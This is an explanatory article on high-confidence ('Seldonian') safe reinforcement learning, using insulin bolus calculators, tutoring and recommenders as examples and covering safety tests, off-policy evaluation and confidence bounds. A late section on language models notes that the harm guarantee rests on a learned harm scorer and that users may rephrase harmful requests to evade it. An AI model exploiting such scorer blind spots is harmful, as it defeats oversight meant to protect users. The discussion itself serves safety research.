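# Reinforcement learning for medicine, tutoring and recommendation when conditions change: the case for high-confidence safety guarantees

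## Why these systems need evidence before they change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a series of decisions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and revises its decision rule to collect more reward. Some of its best-known results come from games and robotics, but researchers have also proposed it for decisions about people, such as how much of a drug a patient should take, which exercise a student should see next, or which item a website should recommend. A revised rule can be worse than the old one, and in these settings a person bears the consequences. The designer must therefore decide how much evidence to require before the program replaces the rule already in use. One proposal, from Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts and collaborators, is to adopt a new rule only if a statistical test on recorded data shows, at a confidence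 level the user chose beforehand, that it will do no worse than the old one.

### A calculator for insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, and have to inject it. Before meals, many use a bolus calculator, a program in an insulin pump or phone that suggests the dose. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its approach with a simple calculator that has two personal settings. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the amount by which one unit lowers blood sugar, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The calculator divides the carbohydrate in the meal by the ratio, divides the gap between current and target blood sugar by the correction factor, and adds the two results.

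A doctor cannot tell from a diabetic patient's age and weight which insulin settings are right, so the first prescription is an educated guess. The dose is the grams of carbohydrate in a meal divided by one setting, plus the amount by which blood sugar exceeds its target divided by the other. For a 60-gram meal and a reading of 133 against a target of 108, settings of 10 and 12.5 give 6 plus 2, or 8 units, while settings of 8.5 and 10 give about 9.6. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, describes a simulated adult for whom the first pair was close to the best possible and the second caused frequent low blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term. Too much can cause confusion, coma and even death, and severe episodes of low blood sugar can triple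 a patient's five-year mortality.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here, the situation is a blood sugar reading and a meal, the action is a dose, and the calculator's two settings determine the policy. An episode is one complete run of decisions, which for the calculator is a day with three meals. The return is the total reward collected in one episode. Thomas and colleagues give a penalty for every minute that blood sugar is off target, and the penalty is twice as large below the target as it is equally far above. They average the penalties over the day, which ranks days the same way a total would. A perfect day scores zero and every other day is negative. The performance of a policy is its expected return, the average over an endless run of days, so any real record gives only an estimate.

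The baseline policy is the one now in use and accepted as safe, such as the doctor's initial prescription. The logging policy is the one that chose the actions in the recorded data. They are often the same, but a clinic may have records from settings it stopped using years ago. In the 2019 design, the doctor names a range for each setting (8.5 to 11 for the ratio, 10 to 15 for the correction factor) and the calculator draws a new pair from those ranges every day. Learning depends on this variation, because if the calculator used the same pair every day, the records would contain no information about how any other pair performs.

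### What medicine, tutoring and recommendation have in common

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems, describes a program that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where it could crash any number of times, and then raced it with a fixed policy. Opponents varied, but the cars' physics, the available actions and the goal stayed the same. The survey identifies two obstacles to similar success in systems that deal with people. The first is limited interaction, meaning that the program cannot experiment at length, either on the people concerned or in a faithful simulator. The second is change in the environment, large enough that designers must update the learning system before they use it again.

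Interaction is limited partly because it can do harm. Reinforcement learning needs exploration, which means taking actions of uncertain value to find out what they do. With insulin the danger is plain. It is less dramatic in HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that Gazi and colleagues use as their case study, which decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk. Too many suggestions burden people or teach them to ignore the phone, and someone who deletes the app supplies no further data. A tutoring program that tries out a poor sequence of exercises wastes the student's time. In online advertising, which is closely related to recommendation, Thomas and colleagues point to lost clicks, which can lead to lost revenue and lost customers.

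Data are scarce for the same reason, though more so in some applications than in others. Doctors usually readjust a calculator's settings every three to six months, and six months yields about 180 episodes. A large website logs far more visits, though few from any single user. Thomas and colleagues consider their most demanding statistical tests practical for data on that scale but often impractical elsewhere.

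These systems can be cautious because an acceptable policy already exists, such as the doctor's prescription, the order in which a school already teaches its lessons, or the recommender now running. A program that lacks evidence for a change can leave that policy in place. But a guarantee to do no worse than this baseline is only as good as the baseline, and leaving it in place can also do harm. According to the 2017 paper, patients in some countries cannot see a diabetes specialist every few months, so a poor first prescription may stay in place for a long time.

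### People who do not stay the same

In all three domains, people change while the program is learning about them. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*, a study of children and adolescents on automated insulin delivery, found that their insulin needs more than doubled in the 48 months after diagnosis. A dosing ratio that suited such a child in the first month would leave the same child badly underdosed by the end. Other changes are harder to predict. *Beyond Expected Patterns in Insulin Needs of People With Type 1 Diabetes* found frequent changes in insulin needs that carbohydrate intake did not explain. The patterns differed from person to person, and some people had no pattern at all. Students improve as they are taught, so an exercise that challenged them in week one is a waste of time in week ten. Users of a recommender lose interest in what they liked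 last year.

An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of consequences. Two days with identical meals and insulin doses can end differently in a stationary environment, as long as the possible outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. A doubling of insulin needs over four years makes the environment non-stationary, at least for a calculator that uses only the meal and the current glucose reading. Gazi and colleagues point out that data can look non-stationary when the program observes only part of a situation whose underlying rules are fixed. For example, a tutor that could measure a student's knowledge exactly would record learning as a move from one situation to another, and the environment might count as stationary, but real tutors have only answers and clicks to go on.

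Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment does not change over time (stationarity), because the field's standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, includes this assumption. If it holds, data from January are as useful for predicting next week as data from yesterday, so the algorithm can pool all its data and make more precise estimates as records accumulate. Some assumption about how the environment behaves over time is unavoidable. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, observe that if the environment can change arbitrarily, past data put no limit on how a policy will perform tomorrow. They assume instead that performance changes smoothly, which they think is plausible for a medical treatment's effect on a patient or for the usefulness of recommendations as a user's interests shift.

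In a blog post about the 2020 paper, Chandak argues against keeping the stationary assumption even where change is slow. Based on simulations of diabetes treatment and recommendation, Chandak writes that "Slow changes can be more deceptive" and that algorithms that ignore them can become more likely to deploy unsafe policies.

The survey covers more kinds of change than the 2020 paper. Across its first four deployments, HeartSteps moved from sedentary adults in the American Midwest to people with mild hypertension in the Northwest and then to people with obesity in the Southwest. Over its history, the researchers have also dropped options that did not work and added sensors. Chandak and colleagues keep the set of actions fixed and let their consequences drift from one episode to the next. A statistical test may cope with that kind of drift, but people have to redesign the system for a new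 sensor or a new kind of patient. In both cases, scarce data is a reason to use every old record, even though change makes those records less trustworthy.

### "Better on average" and "at most a 5% chance of worse"

Suppose an algorithm uses six months of records to estimate how various other settings would have done, then switches to whichever scored best. A better average in past data is weak evidence that the new settings are better, partly because the data are noisy. Thomas and colleagues simulated 300 days under each of the two pairs of settings in the worked example above, and the daily returns varied widely compared with the difference between the averages. They needed 44,000 simulated days, about 120 years of one patient's life, to chart how performance depends on the two settings.

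Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes that score even weaker evidence of an improvement. Suppose the doctor's settings and twenty alternatives are all equally good, and each has an independent and equally noisy estimate. One of the alternatives will score highest 20 times in 21, and almost as often if every alternative is very slightly worse than the doctor's settings. An algorithm that adopts the settings with the highest score will therefore nearly always make a change, even when there is nothing to gain, and the winning score will tend to overstate the benefit to the patient.

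Thomas and colleagues do not think that penalising low blood sugar more heavily is enough to make the algorithm avoid it, and they seem right. A heavier penalty changes the algorithm's objective, but the algorithm fails to meet its objective when it has little data. Many reinforcement learning methods are proven to approach a good policy as data grow without limit, but that is little help to a patient in the second month. Nobody knows in advance how heavy the penalty would have to be, either.

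The stronger guarantee is that the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of deploying a policy worse than the baseline. This describes the algorithm's behavior across possible records, not the result from any particular one. If the same patient lived through the same six months many times, with different meals and different luck, the algorithm would receive a different record each time, and it would deploy a worse policy in at most 5% of those runs. The user chooses the limit, and could choose 1% and wait longer for a change. An algorithm that always switches can't meet this guarantee with a few days of data, so the algorithm must be allowed to keep the baseline. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms built to such a specification Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The idea has since spread to the training of language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback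 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states an easily overlooked assumption, that declining to change the policy is itself safe.

The 5% limits the chance that the algorithm selects a policy worse than the baseline, not the share of days on which the patient has low blood sugar. A policy that passes the safety test may still produce bad days, as the doctor's own settings do. The 5% also doesn't limit how much worse the policy can be when the algorithm selects a worse one. When the environment changes, the test has to compare how the two policies will perform in the future, and the baseline's future performance is as uncertain as the new policy's.

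### Other things "safe" can mean

Engineers often limit each action a system can take to make it safe. *AIDCare*, a 2026 proof of concept for diabetes care, includes a calculator that subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses and never suggests more than a fixed maximum. A limit like this needs no statistics and holds at every meal. It does not show whether a policy is better or worse than the doctor's, because a calculator can stay under the maximum every time and still cause more low blood sugar over a month. The doctor's ranges in the 2019 experiment were the same type of limit, but they included dangerous settings, and an algorithm without the statistical test often chose them.

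Worst-case methods look for a policy that does acceptably well in every environment on a list. If the list includes one that matches the real patient, the result does not depend on which data happened to be collected. According to the 2017 paper, however, most of these methods perform poorly unless the user can supply a small set of environments that very probably contains the true one. A doctor who knew the patient that well would have less need for a learning algorithm. Methods from control theory that keep a system out of forbidden states have much the same problem, because they also require detailed knowledge of how the system behaves.

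*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts the Seldonian guarantee with conformal methods, which keep the expected loss below a chosen level. Because expected loss is an average, many harmless runs can offset a few terrible ones. The Seldonian guarantee limits how often a bad run happens, but not how bad it is. Which is preferable depends on whether the user can put a sensible number on the loss, which is easier when the loss is measured in clicks than when a patient may fall into a coma.

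A designer can combine several of these protections. Thomas and colleagues set the doctor's ranges as a hard limit on the calculator and ran the statistical test on the policies within those ranges.

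## The guarantee and the safety test

Thomas and colleagues put their requirement into one inequality:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the whole data set, such as six months of one patient's records. The algorithm, a, takes a data set and returns a policy, so a(D) is the policy it returns for those records. The function g measures how much undesirable behaviour a policy produces, and any value above zero is unacceptable. The user chooses the failure probability, δ, which is the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy.

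For the insulin calculator, the user supplies a score for each day's low blood sugar, and g is the average score under the new policy minus the average under the baseline. The simplest score is 1 for a day with a dangerous low and 0 for any other day, which makes g the increase in the share of days with a dangerous low. A user can also build a second probability into g. In one of the paper's examples, g is above zero whenever a tumour classifier misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The 0.1% is a rate across patients, while δ refers to the chance that training produces a classifier that exceeds that rate.

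### Only the data are random

The only random quantity in the inequality is D, the record the algorithm happens to receive. A given pair of calculator settings either raises this patient's average low-sugar score or does not, even if nobody knows which, so δ = 5% cannot mean that these particular settings have a 95% chance of being safe. Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected a requirement of that kind, because the probability that a fixed policy is safe can only be 0 or 1.

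They also applied the inequality to the whole algorithm, including its search for a good policy, and rejected a version that lets the algorithm return any policy the data support with 95% confidence. Under that version, the chance of returning an unsafe policy could be as high as δ times the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. With δ at 5%, that limit reaches 100% at twenty policies, which leaves no guarantee.

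A user can name several harms, each with its own g and δ. The inequalities hold separately, so with two harms at 5% each, the chance of violating at least one can reach 10%. A user who needs both limits to hold together has to combine them in a single g. The designer looks for the most useful algorithm that satisfies every inequality. That algorithm usually can't be found, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the inequalities and is designed to be useful, even if a more useful one exists.

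An earlier version of the guarantee could rule out only poor performance. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user picks a minimum performance and a δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. With a separate g, a doctor can forbid an increase in low blood sugar even when the policy causing it would improve the overall return.

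### From the user to the designer

Most machine learning algorithms maximise an objective. A user who wants to prevent some harm can either restrict the algorithm to a list of harmless policies or subtract a penalty from the objective. To make the list, the user must already know which policies do harm. If the user chooses a penalty, they must also decide how much weight to give it, which Thomas and colleagues show is hard, using invented job applicants.

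The researchers generated simulated records of 1,000 applicants in two groups and fitted a line that predicted aptitude from résumé quality. Aptitudes mostly lay between −3 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the line favoured one group over the other by an average of 0.67. Adding a penalty on this gap, with a weight of about 4.9, reduced the average gap to 0.1. The researchers could find that weight only because they could generate as many applicants as they liked, which an employer with 1,000 real records cannot do.

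In the Seldonian version, the user states the limit itself (a gap of at most 0.1) and a δ. The designer must build an algorithm that respects the limit without knowing how the user's data are distributed. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same group, defends this division of labour by arguing that the people who apply these algorithms are often experts in their own field but not in statistics. When a system misbehaves, the group would rather ask how the designer could have enabled the user to prevent it than what the user did wrong.

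The designer also has to give the user a way to express g. For the calculator, a medical researcher can look at traces of blood sugar and mark the ones that contain dangerous lows, without knowing which settings cause them. In another experiment, on the records of 43,303 university students, the user could type a formula, such as one limiting the difference between men's and women's false negative rates to 0.1.

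Users still have to make some decisions that an algorithm's designers cannot make for them. Thomas and colleagues list questions that clinicians would have to settle before any real use, such as whether to accept a slight increase in mild low blood sugar in return for a large reduction in high blood sugar, and how much of an increase counts as "slight".

### Split the data, pick a candidate, test it

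The general-purpose algorithm first splits the data into two parts. In the regression experiments, 20% went to the search and 80% to the safety test.

The algorithm uses the first part of the data to choose one policy, the candidate, that it predicts will perform well and pass the safety test. It then runs the test on the second part, the held-out data. The candidate was not in use on the held-out days, so the algorithm reweights what happened under the old policy to estimate how much the candidate would have changed each day's low-sugar score. From these estimates it computes an upper confidence bound, U, which is at least as large as the true g with probability 1 − δ or more. If U is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the baseline policy stays in use.

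Suppose the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. The true g of that policy is above zero, but the policy passed the safety test, so U was at or below zero. U was therefore below the true g, which by construction happens with probability at most δ. This proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate. A poor search makes the algorithm less useful because more candidates fail the test, but the probability of returning an unacceptable policy is still at most δ.

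The proof treats No Solution Found as acceptable by definition, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the inequality. A guarantee alone is therefore no evidence that an algorithm is any good. Evaluating it also requires knowing how often it finds an improvement. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit applications where the system has to make a new decision and has no acceptable rule to fall back on.

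No Solution Found can mean that there is too little data or that the request is impossible to satisfy. In the applicant example, the two groups differ in average aptitude, so no line can give them nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average errors. A user who asks for both should get No Solution Found however much data there is. Because the output is the same in both cases, a doctor can't tell whether to wait another month for more data or rethink the constraint. The authors list explaining the failure as an open problem.

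### Why the search and the test need different data

Suppose twenty candidate settings all make low blood sugar very slightly more common, and the algorithm tests each of them at the 5% level. Each one passes about 5% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one would pass in 64% of runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a hundred candidates, at least one would pass in more than 99% of runs. Tests on the same records are not independent, which usually makes the problem smaller, but a search over continuous settings covers far more than a hundred possibilities. *Conformal Policy Control* describes the same problem for an algorithm that estimates every policy's risk and picks the most aggressive one that still looks safe.

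Held-out data avoid this problem because the algorithm chooses a candidate without using them, then tests only that candidate on them. An engineer can easily lose this protection by adjusting a candidate that failed and testing it again on the same days, because the test data then influence the choice of candidate.

Splitting the data means that days spent on the search cannot help to prove safety. If the list of candidates is short and fixed in advance, we can instead test every candidate on all the data and divide δ among the tests, as Thomas and colleagues did for the insulin calculator. With 27 candidates and one more bound for the baseline, a δ of 5% leaves about 0.18% for each bound. At 100 days, that makes the safety margin about 1.8 times as wide as a single test at 5% would need. The margin would be wider still with thousands of candidates, so the method suits a doctor who has a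 few specific ideas about how to change the settings.

*SNPL* (2025) tries to use all the data for both purposes. It relies on algorithmic stability, the idea that a choice that barely depends on any single record cannot closely fit chance patterns in the data. It reports detection rates up to 300% better on data from a project to personalise text messages.

### A worked example

Suppose the held-out estimates of the daily change in low-sugar score average −0.03, an improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The one-sided bound from Student's t-test is

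U = average + t × (standard deviation ÷ √n)

where n is the number of held-out days and t is a multiplier from a standard table, which depends on δ and n. At δ = 5%:

| Held-out days | Standard deviation ÷ √n | t | Upper bound U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 1.711 | +0.004 | No Solution Found |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.660 | −0.013 | candidate policy |

The estimated benefit is the same in both rows. At this level of confidence, the data are still compatible with a small increase in low blood sugar after 25 days, but not after 100. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the candidate would first pass at 32 days. With a 20/80 split, 100 held-out days require 125 days of records, or about four months.

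A failed test is weak evidence against a candidate. If the true change is −0.03, a test on 25 days passes the candidate only about four times in ten, compared with about nine in ten on 100 days.

The result also depends on δ. At δ = 10%, the multiplier for 25 days falls to 1.318, the bound becomes −0.004, and the same candidate passes on the same records. The user therefore has to choose δ before seeing the result. A doctor who starts at 5%, gets No Solution Found and then relaxes δ to 10% has not run a 5% test. If the doctor could have kept relaxing δ after further failures, this was not a proper 10% test either, because δ was not fixed in advance.

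### "Quasi-Seldonian" algorithms

The t bound is exact only if the average of the daily estimates follows a normal distribution. This is usually close to true with many days of data, but may not be with few. Other bounds, such as Hoeffding's inequality, require only that the values lie within a known range, but they are so conservative that an algorithm may need an impractical amount of data before anything passes the safety test. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on assumptions that are "reasonable but false", as the t-test does. Its true failure probability should be close to δ, but nobody has proved that it is at most δ.

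They defend the t-test by pointing out that scientists accept it everywhere, including in high-risk medical research. That is fair for outcomes that vary a little every day, but much less so for rare disasters. Suppose the user allows severe lows on 1% of days, the candidate causes them on 2%, and the algorithm has 25 days of data from running the candidate itself. There is about a 60% chance that those days include no severe lows. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the t bound on the rate is also zero and the dangerous candidate passes. The failure probability is therefore about 60%, although the user asked for 5%. A graded score such as the calculator's, which also counts mild lows, avoids the worst of this problem because it is rarely zero.

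The authors ask designers to state which false assumptions an algorithm makes. They also object to designers declaring that an algorithm is only for normally distributed data and then dropping "quasi" from its name, because real data will not satisfy that restriction and the user may never learn of it.

Later work has strengthened other parts of the proof. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a free software package from the same group, lists research on computer-checkable proofs of the guarantees. A checked proof rules out mathematical errors, but for the guarantee to hold, the held-out days must still resemble the days on which the patient will use the policy.

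### Most deployed policies can still be harmful

With δ at 5%, each run of the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of ending in a harmful policy, but more than 5% of the policies that pass the test can be harmful. Suppose 100 clinics each run the algorithm once on their own data. In 90 of them, the search produces a harmful candidate, which passes 5% of the time. In the other 10, the candidate is good but passes only 20% of the time because data are scarce. On average, 4.5 harmful and 2 good candidates pass. The guarantee holds because only 4.5% of all runs end in a harmful policy, but 69% of the deployed policies (4.5 of 6.5) are harmful.

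Medical screening has the same problem. When few people have a disease, most positive results can be false even if the test is accurate. A patient whose calculator has just changed cares about the 69%, and δ alone does not limit it.

The example is close to a worst case. A harmful candidate passes 5% of the time only if it is barely harmful. In the worked example with 100 days, a candidate that raised the score by 0.01 would pass roughly once in 200 tries, so most of the harmful policies that pass will be only slightly harmful. The share of deployed policies that are harmful also depends heavily on the search and the amount of data. If half the candidates were good and 80% of those passed, about 6% of deployed policies (2.5 of 42.5) would be harmful. The quality of the search therefore matters, even though the proof does not depend on it. In the paper's design, the search looks for candidates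 that will pass by a comfortable margin.

A different kind of method limits the harmful share directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts from a set of a model's answers already marked as good or bad. It looks for a cut-off on the model's uncertainty that, with high confidence, keeps the share of bad answers among the accepted ones below a chosen limit. If no cut-off works, it reports that the limit is unattainable. This method needs many accepted cases with known outcomes. A question-answering system can collect those, but a clinic that changes one patient's settings a few times a year can't. For the clinic, a limit on the failure rate per run may be the best available.

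### Harms that nobody defined

Thomas and colleagues say from the start that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. A mild case occurred in their own experiment, where they constrained only low blood sugar and the algorithm's new settings often left the simulated patient with more high blood sugar than before. They answer that the algorithm did what the user asked, and that a user who minds can add a second constraint. They also tried a constraint on high blood sugar, and the algorithm respected it.

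This answer works for harms that somebody thinks of, but every additional constraint is one more test that a candidate can fail. Combining all the harms into one weighted score would avoid the extra tests, but it would not limit each harm individually, because a large enough gain on one measure could offset a loss on another. *TAME* (2026), a paper on acceptance tests for systems that repeatedly revise themselves, cites earlier work that constrains several returns separately for this reason.

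The paper offers no statistical remedy for a harm that nobody foresaw, and it is hard to see how there could be one, because a test needs something to measure. The remaining safeguard is a person who watches the system in use and can restore the old policy.

Thomas and colleagues wrote in the 2017 version of their paper that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a learning algorithm will never behave undesirably. UMass Amherst adds that an algorithm that had to be certain could never act. Both points are sound responses to critics who could also object to allowing any failure probability in a system that may injure people. They apply equally to a doctor who adjusts the settings by hand. Doctors rarely have to state their failure probability, though, and a stated number at least gives patients and regulators something to dispute.

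### People behind the average

In all these examples, g is an average, and an average can improve while some people get worse. Suppose a new lesson order raises the test scores of nine students in ten by 5 points and lowers the scores of the rest by 10. The average rises by 3.5 points. With data from enough students, the new order is almost certain to pass a safety test based on the average score.

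When a calculator learns from one patient's records and serves only that patient, the average is taken over that patient's days. The problem is worse for a tutor or recommender that learns from thousands of people and applies one policy to all of them.

Users who know which groups to worry about can define a g for each. They can also use a single g to limit the gap between two groups, as the student experiment did for men and women. Either way, each group needs enough held-out data, which is hardest to get for the small groups that most need protection. If nobody can name the groups in advance, a user can replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. UMass Amherst lists research on reducing the data these guarantees need.

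*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents algorithms that train on one set of environments and give guarantees for new ones drawn from the same distribution. If each patient counts as an environment, the guarantee extends to a new patient who is not in the data, provided that this patient comes from the same population. Because the guarantee is about a patient drawn at random, it does not establish that the policy is safe for a particular patient with an unusual metabolism.

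### The same test for language models

Researchers have applied the design to training language models from human preferences. Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, add a safety test for policies learned without direct access to the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, also from 2025, uses the same design, with a data split, one candidate model and a t-test on held-out prompts. Here g is the average harmfulness of the model's responses minus a tolerance. In 30 trials with a small model at δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model.

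Zero failures in 30 trials is limited evidence of safety, because an algorithm with a true failure rate of 9% would have no failures in 30 trials about 6% of the time. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. The paper's proof of its guarantee assumes that the harm estimates follow a normal distribution, though the paper notes that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test. By the 2019 paper's standard, this assumption makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

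The larger weakness is in g, because the harm scores come from a second model, trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. The guarantee therefore covers harm as that model scores it, and if the model wrongly rates a response as harmless, so does the test. The guarantee also assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts as in training, but the paper notes that they may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

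## Estimating and bounding an untried policy's performance

The safety test has to estimate a candidate policy's performance from records that another policy, the logging policy, produced. This task is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method weights each recorded episode by how often the candidate would have made the same series of choices, relative to the logging policy. If the candidate would have made them twice as often, the episode counts twice.

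### Reweighting old records

Written out as a sum over all possible episodes, the candidate's performance is

performance = Σ (probability under candidate) × return

We can multiply and divide each term by the episode's probability under the logging policy without changing the total:

performance = Σ (probability under logging policy) × w × return

where w = (probability under candidate) ÷ (probability under logging policy)

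The second sum is an average over episodes that the logging policy produces, and the records are a sample of those episodes. If we multiply each recorded return by w and average the results, we get an estimate that is correct on average. This method is called importance sampling, and w is the importance weight.

The probability of a whole episode depends on how a patient's body responds to each dose, which nobody knows. But the response to a given dose is the same whichever policy chose it, so its probability cancels out of the ratio. What remains is one factor per decision:

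w = [π_c(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_l(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_c(a_T|s_T) ÷ π_l(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in situation s, and T is the number of decisions. The labels c and l refer to the candidate policy and the logging policy.

This formula multiplies the reward after breakfast by a factor for the choice made at dinner, which cannot have affected it. The per-decision form drops such factors. If w_t is the product of the first t factors and r_t is the reward after decision t, each episode contributes

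w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

The dropped factors average 1, so the estimate is less noisy and still correct on average. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) use this form for most of their applications at the software company Adobe, which include recommending advertisements.

Importance sampling requires the system to have recorded each action it took and the probability of taking it. The logging policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the candidate policy might take. For example, if the logging policy never gave more than 10 units of insulin, the records contain no information about the effect of giving 12.

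*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that when returns are never negative, untried actions can lower the estimate but not raise it, because the missing episodes would have added zero or more. A lower bound on performance therefore still holds. An estimate of harm, however, leaves out whatever harm the untried doses would do, so the candidate policy looks safer than it is. The insulin calculator's penalties cause the same problem because they make returns negative. The remedy is to rescale returns so that the worst possible episode scores 0 and the best scores 1, as Thomas and colleagues do, and to count harm avoided instead of harm done.

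### Why long episodes need so much data

Suppose the logging policy picks each of two doses with probability 0.5 and the candidate picks the first with probability 0.8. Each decision multiplies the episode's weight by 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) if the patient received the first dose and by 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5) if the patient received the second. With ten decisions, an episode in which the patient received the first dose every time has a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. An episode with five of each has a weight of about 0.1. Only 17% of episodes have a weight above 1, but on average they account for 88% of the total weight.

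The mean squared weight shows how noisy the estimate will be. It is 1.36 for one decision (half of 1.6² plus half of 0.4²), about 22 for ten decisions and about 10,000 for thirty. If every episode has a return of exactly 1, both policies perform identically and all the noise comes from the weights. The variance of the weighted returns is then the mean squared weight minus 1. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes about 2,100 episodes of ten decisions or a million episodes of thirty, a growth that researchers call the curse of horizon.

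The per-decision form reduces the variance but does not stop it from growing exponentially. If the reward arrives in ten equal parts, one after each decision, the variance falls from about 20.6 to 3.4.

The insulin calculator avoids most of this problem because it draws its settings only once a day, so each episode has one factor, however many meals follow. That factor can still be large. If the logging policy draws evenly from the doctor's ranges and the candidate draws evenly from only a tenth of that area, nine days in ten get a weight of zero and the others get a weight of 10. The problem is worse if the candidate has no randomness. In the two-dose example, if the candidate always gives the first dose, only one ten-decision episode in 1,024 gets a nonzero weight.

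### When nobody recorded the probabilities

A program can store the probability of each choice it makes, but doctors do not choose treatments by drawing from a known distribution. Anyone who uses their records has to estimate how often they gave each treatment to similar patients. Hanna, Niekum and Stone found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) that estimated probabilities often give a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the true ones, as long as they are estimated from the same data as the returns.

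A one-decision version of the two-dose example shows why. Suppose the logging policy happened to pick the first dose in 56 of 100 episodes. With the true probability of 0.5, the weights average 1.07 instead of 1, and if all returns are equal the estimate is 7% too high. With the estimated probability of 0.56, the weights become 0.8 ÷ 0.56 and 0.2 ÷ 0.44, which average exactly 1, so the chance excess of first doses no longer inflates the estimate.

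*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proved that estimating the logging policy's probabilities reduces variance in large samples, and that letting the estimates depend on more of the patient's history reduces it further. This introduces bias in small samples, and the paper's upper bound on that bias grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The proof also assumes that the model used for the estimates can represent how the logging policy actually chose actions.

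The bias means the safety test's bound can no longer be exact, because exact bounds need weighted returns that average no more than the true performance. More data shrinks this bias but doesn't help if doctors acted on information missing from the records, a problem known as hidden confounding.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

An estimate becomes a lower confidence bound when we subtract a margin for error. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin:

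lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of episodes and b is the largest value that a weighted return could take. The inequality assumes only that the episodes are independent and that every weighted return lies between 0 and b. Under these assumptions, the bound exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ, for any sample size and any shape of distribution. The independence assumption is restrictive for one patient's records, though, because a high reading at bedtime affects the next morning's reading.

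The larger b is, the more episodes are needed. With returns between 0 and 1, b is the largest weight, which is 110 in the ten-decision example. A margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence then requires about 1.8 million episodes. If the candidate policy itself had generated the data, b would be 1 and 150 episodes would be enough.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the standard deviation of the weighted returns, s:

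lower bound = average − s × √(2 ln(2/δ) ÷ n) − 7b ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1))

It makes the same assumptions and is also exact. It divides b by n instead of √n, so the largest possible weight matters much less once there are many records. In the same example, with every return equal to 1, it needs about 31,000 episodes.

In longer problems, b can be far larger than anything in the data. Thomas and colleagues used mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 20 decisions per episode, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 episodes was 316.

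They solve this by replacing every weighted return above a cut-off, c, with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on performance. They then apply the empirical Bernstein formula with c in place of b. The only new requirement is that returns are never negative. A high cut-off leaves a wide margin, but a low one discards too much of the return. The algorithm therefore uses a twentieth of the episodes to predict which cut-off will give the highest bound. It computes the bound from the remaining episodes, because the proof requires a cut-off that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound.

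In the two-dose example with 5,000 episodes, the ordinary Bernstein bound would typically be 0.36 below the truth. A cut-off of 27.5 lowers the average by 0.08 but brings the bound to within about 0.25. On the mountain car data, the difference was enormous. The average weighted return was 0.191, and these were the 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
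| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Cut-off bound | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are uninformative because the true performance could not be below 0. Anderson's inequality gives a tighter bound because it depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible value. However, it requires all episodes to come from the same distribution, so it cannot be applied to records from several logging policies.

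### Student's t and the bootstrap

The t-test from the safety test's worked example also gives a lower bound if we subtract its margin, t × s ÷ √n, instead of adding it. The margin does not depend on b, and in the two-dose example about 5,600 episodes reduce it to 0.1. However, the coverage is approximate because the average is rarely exactly normal.

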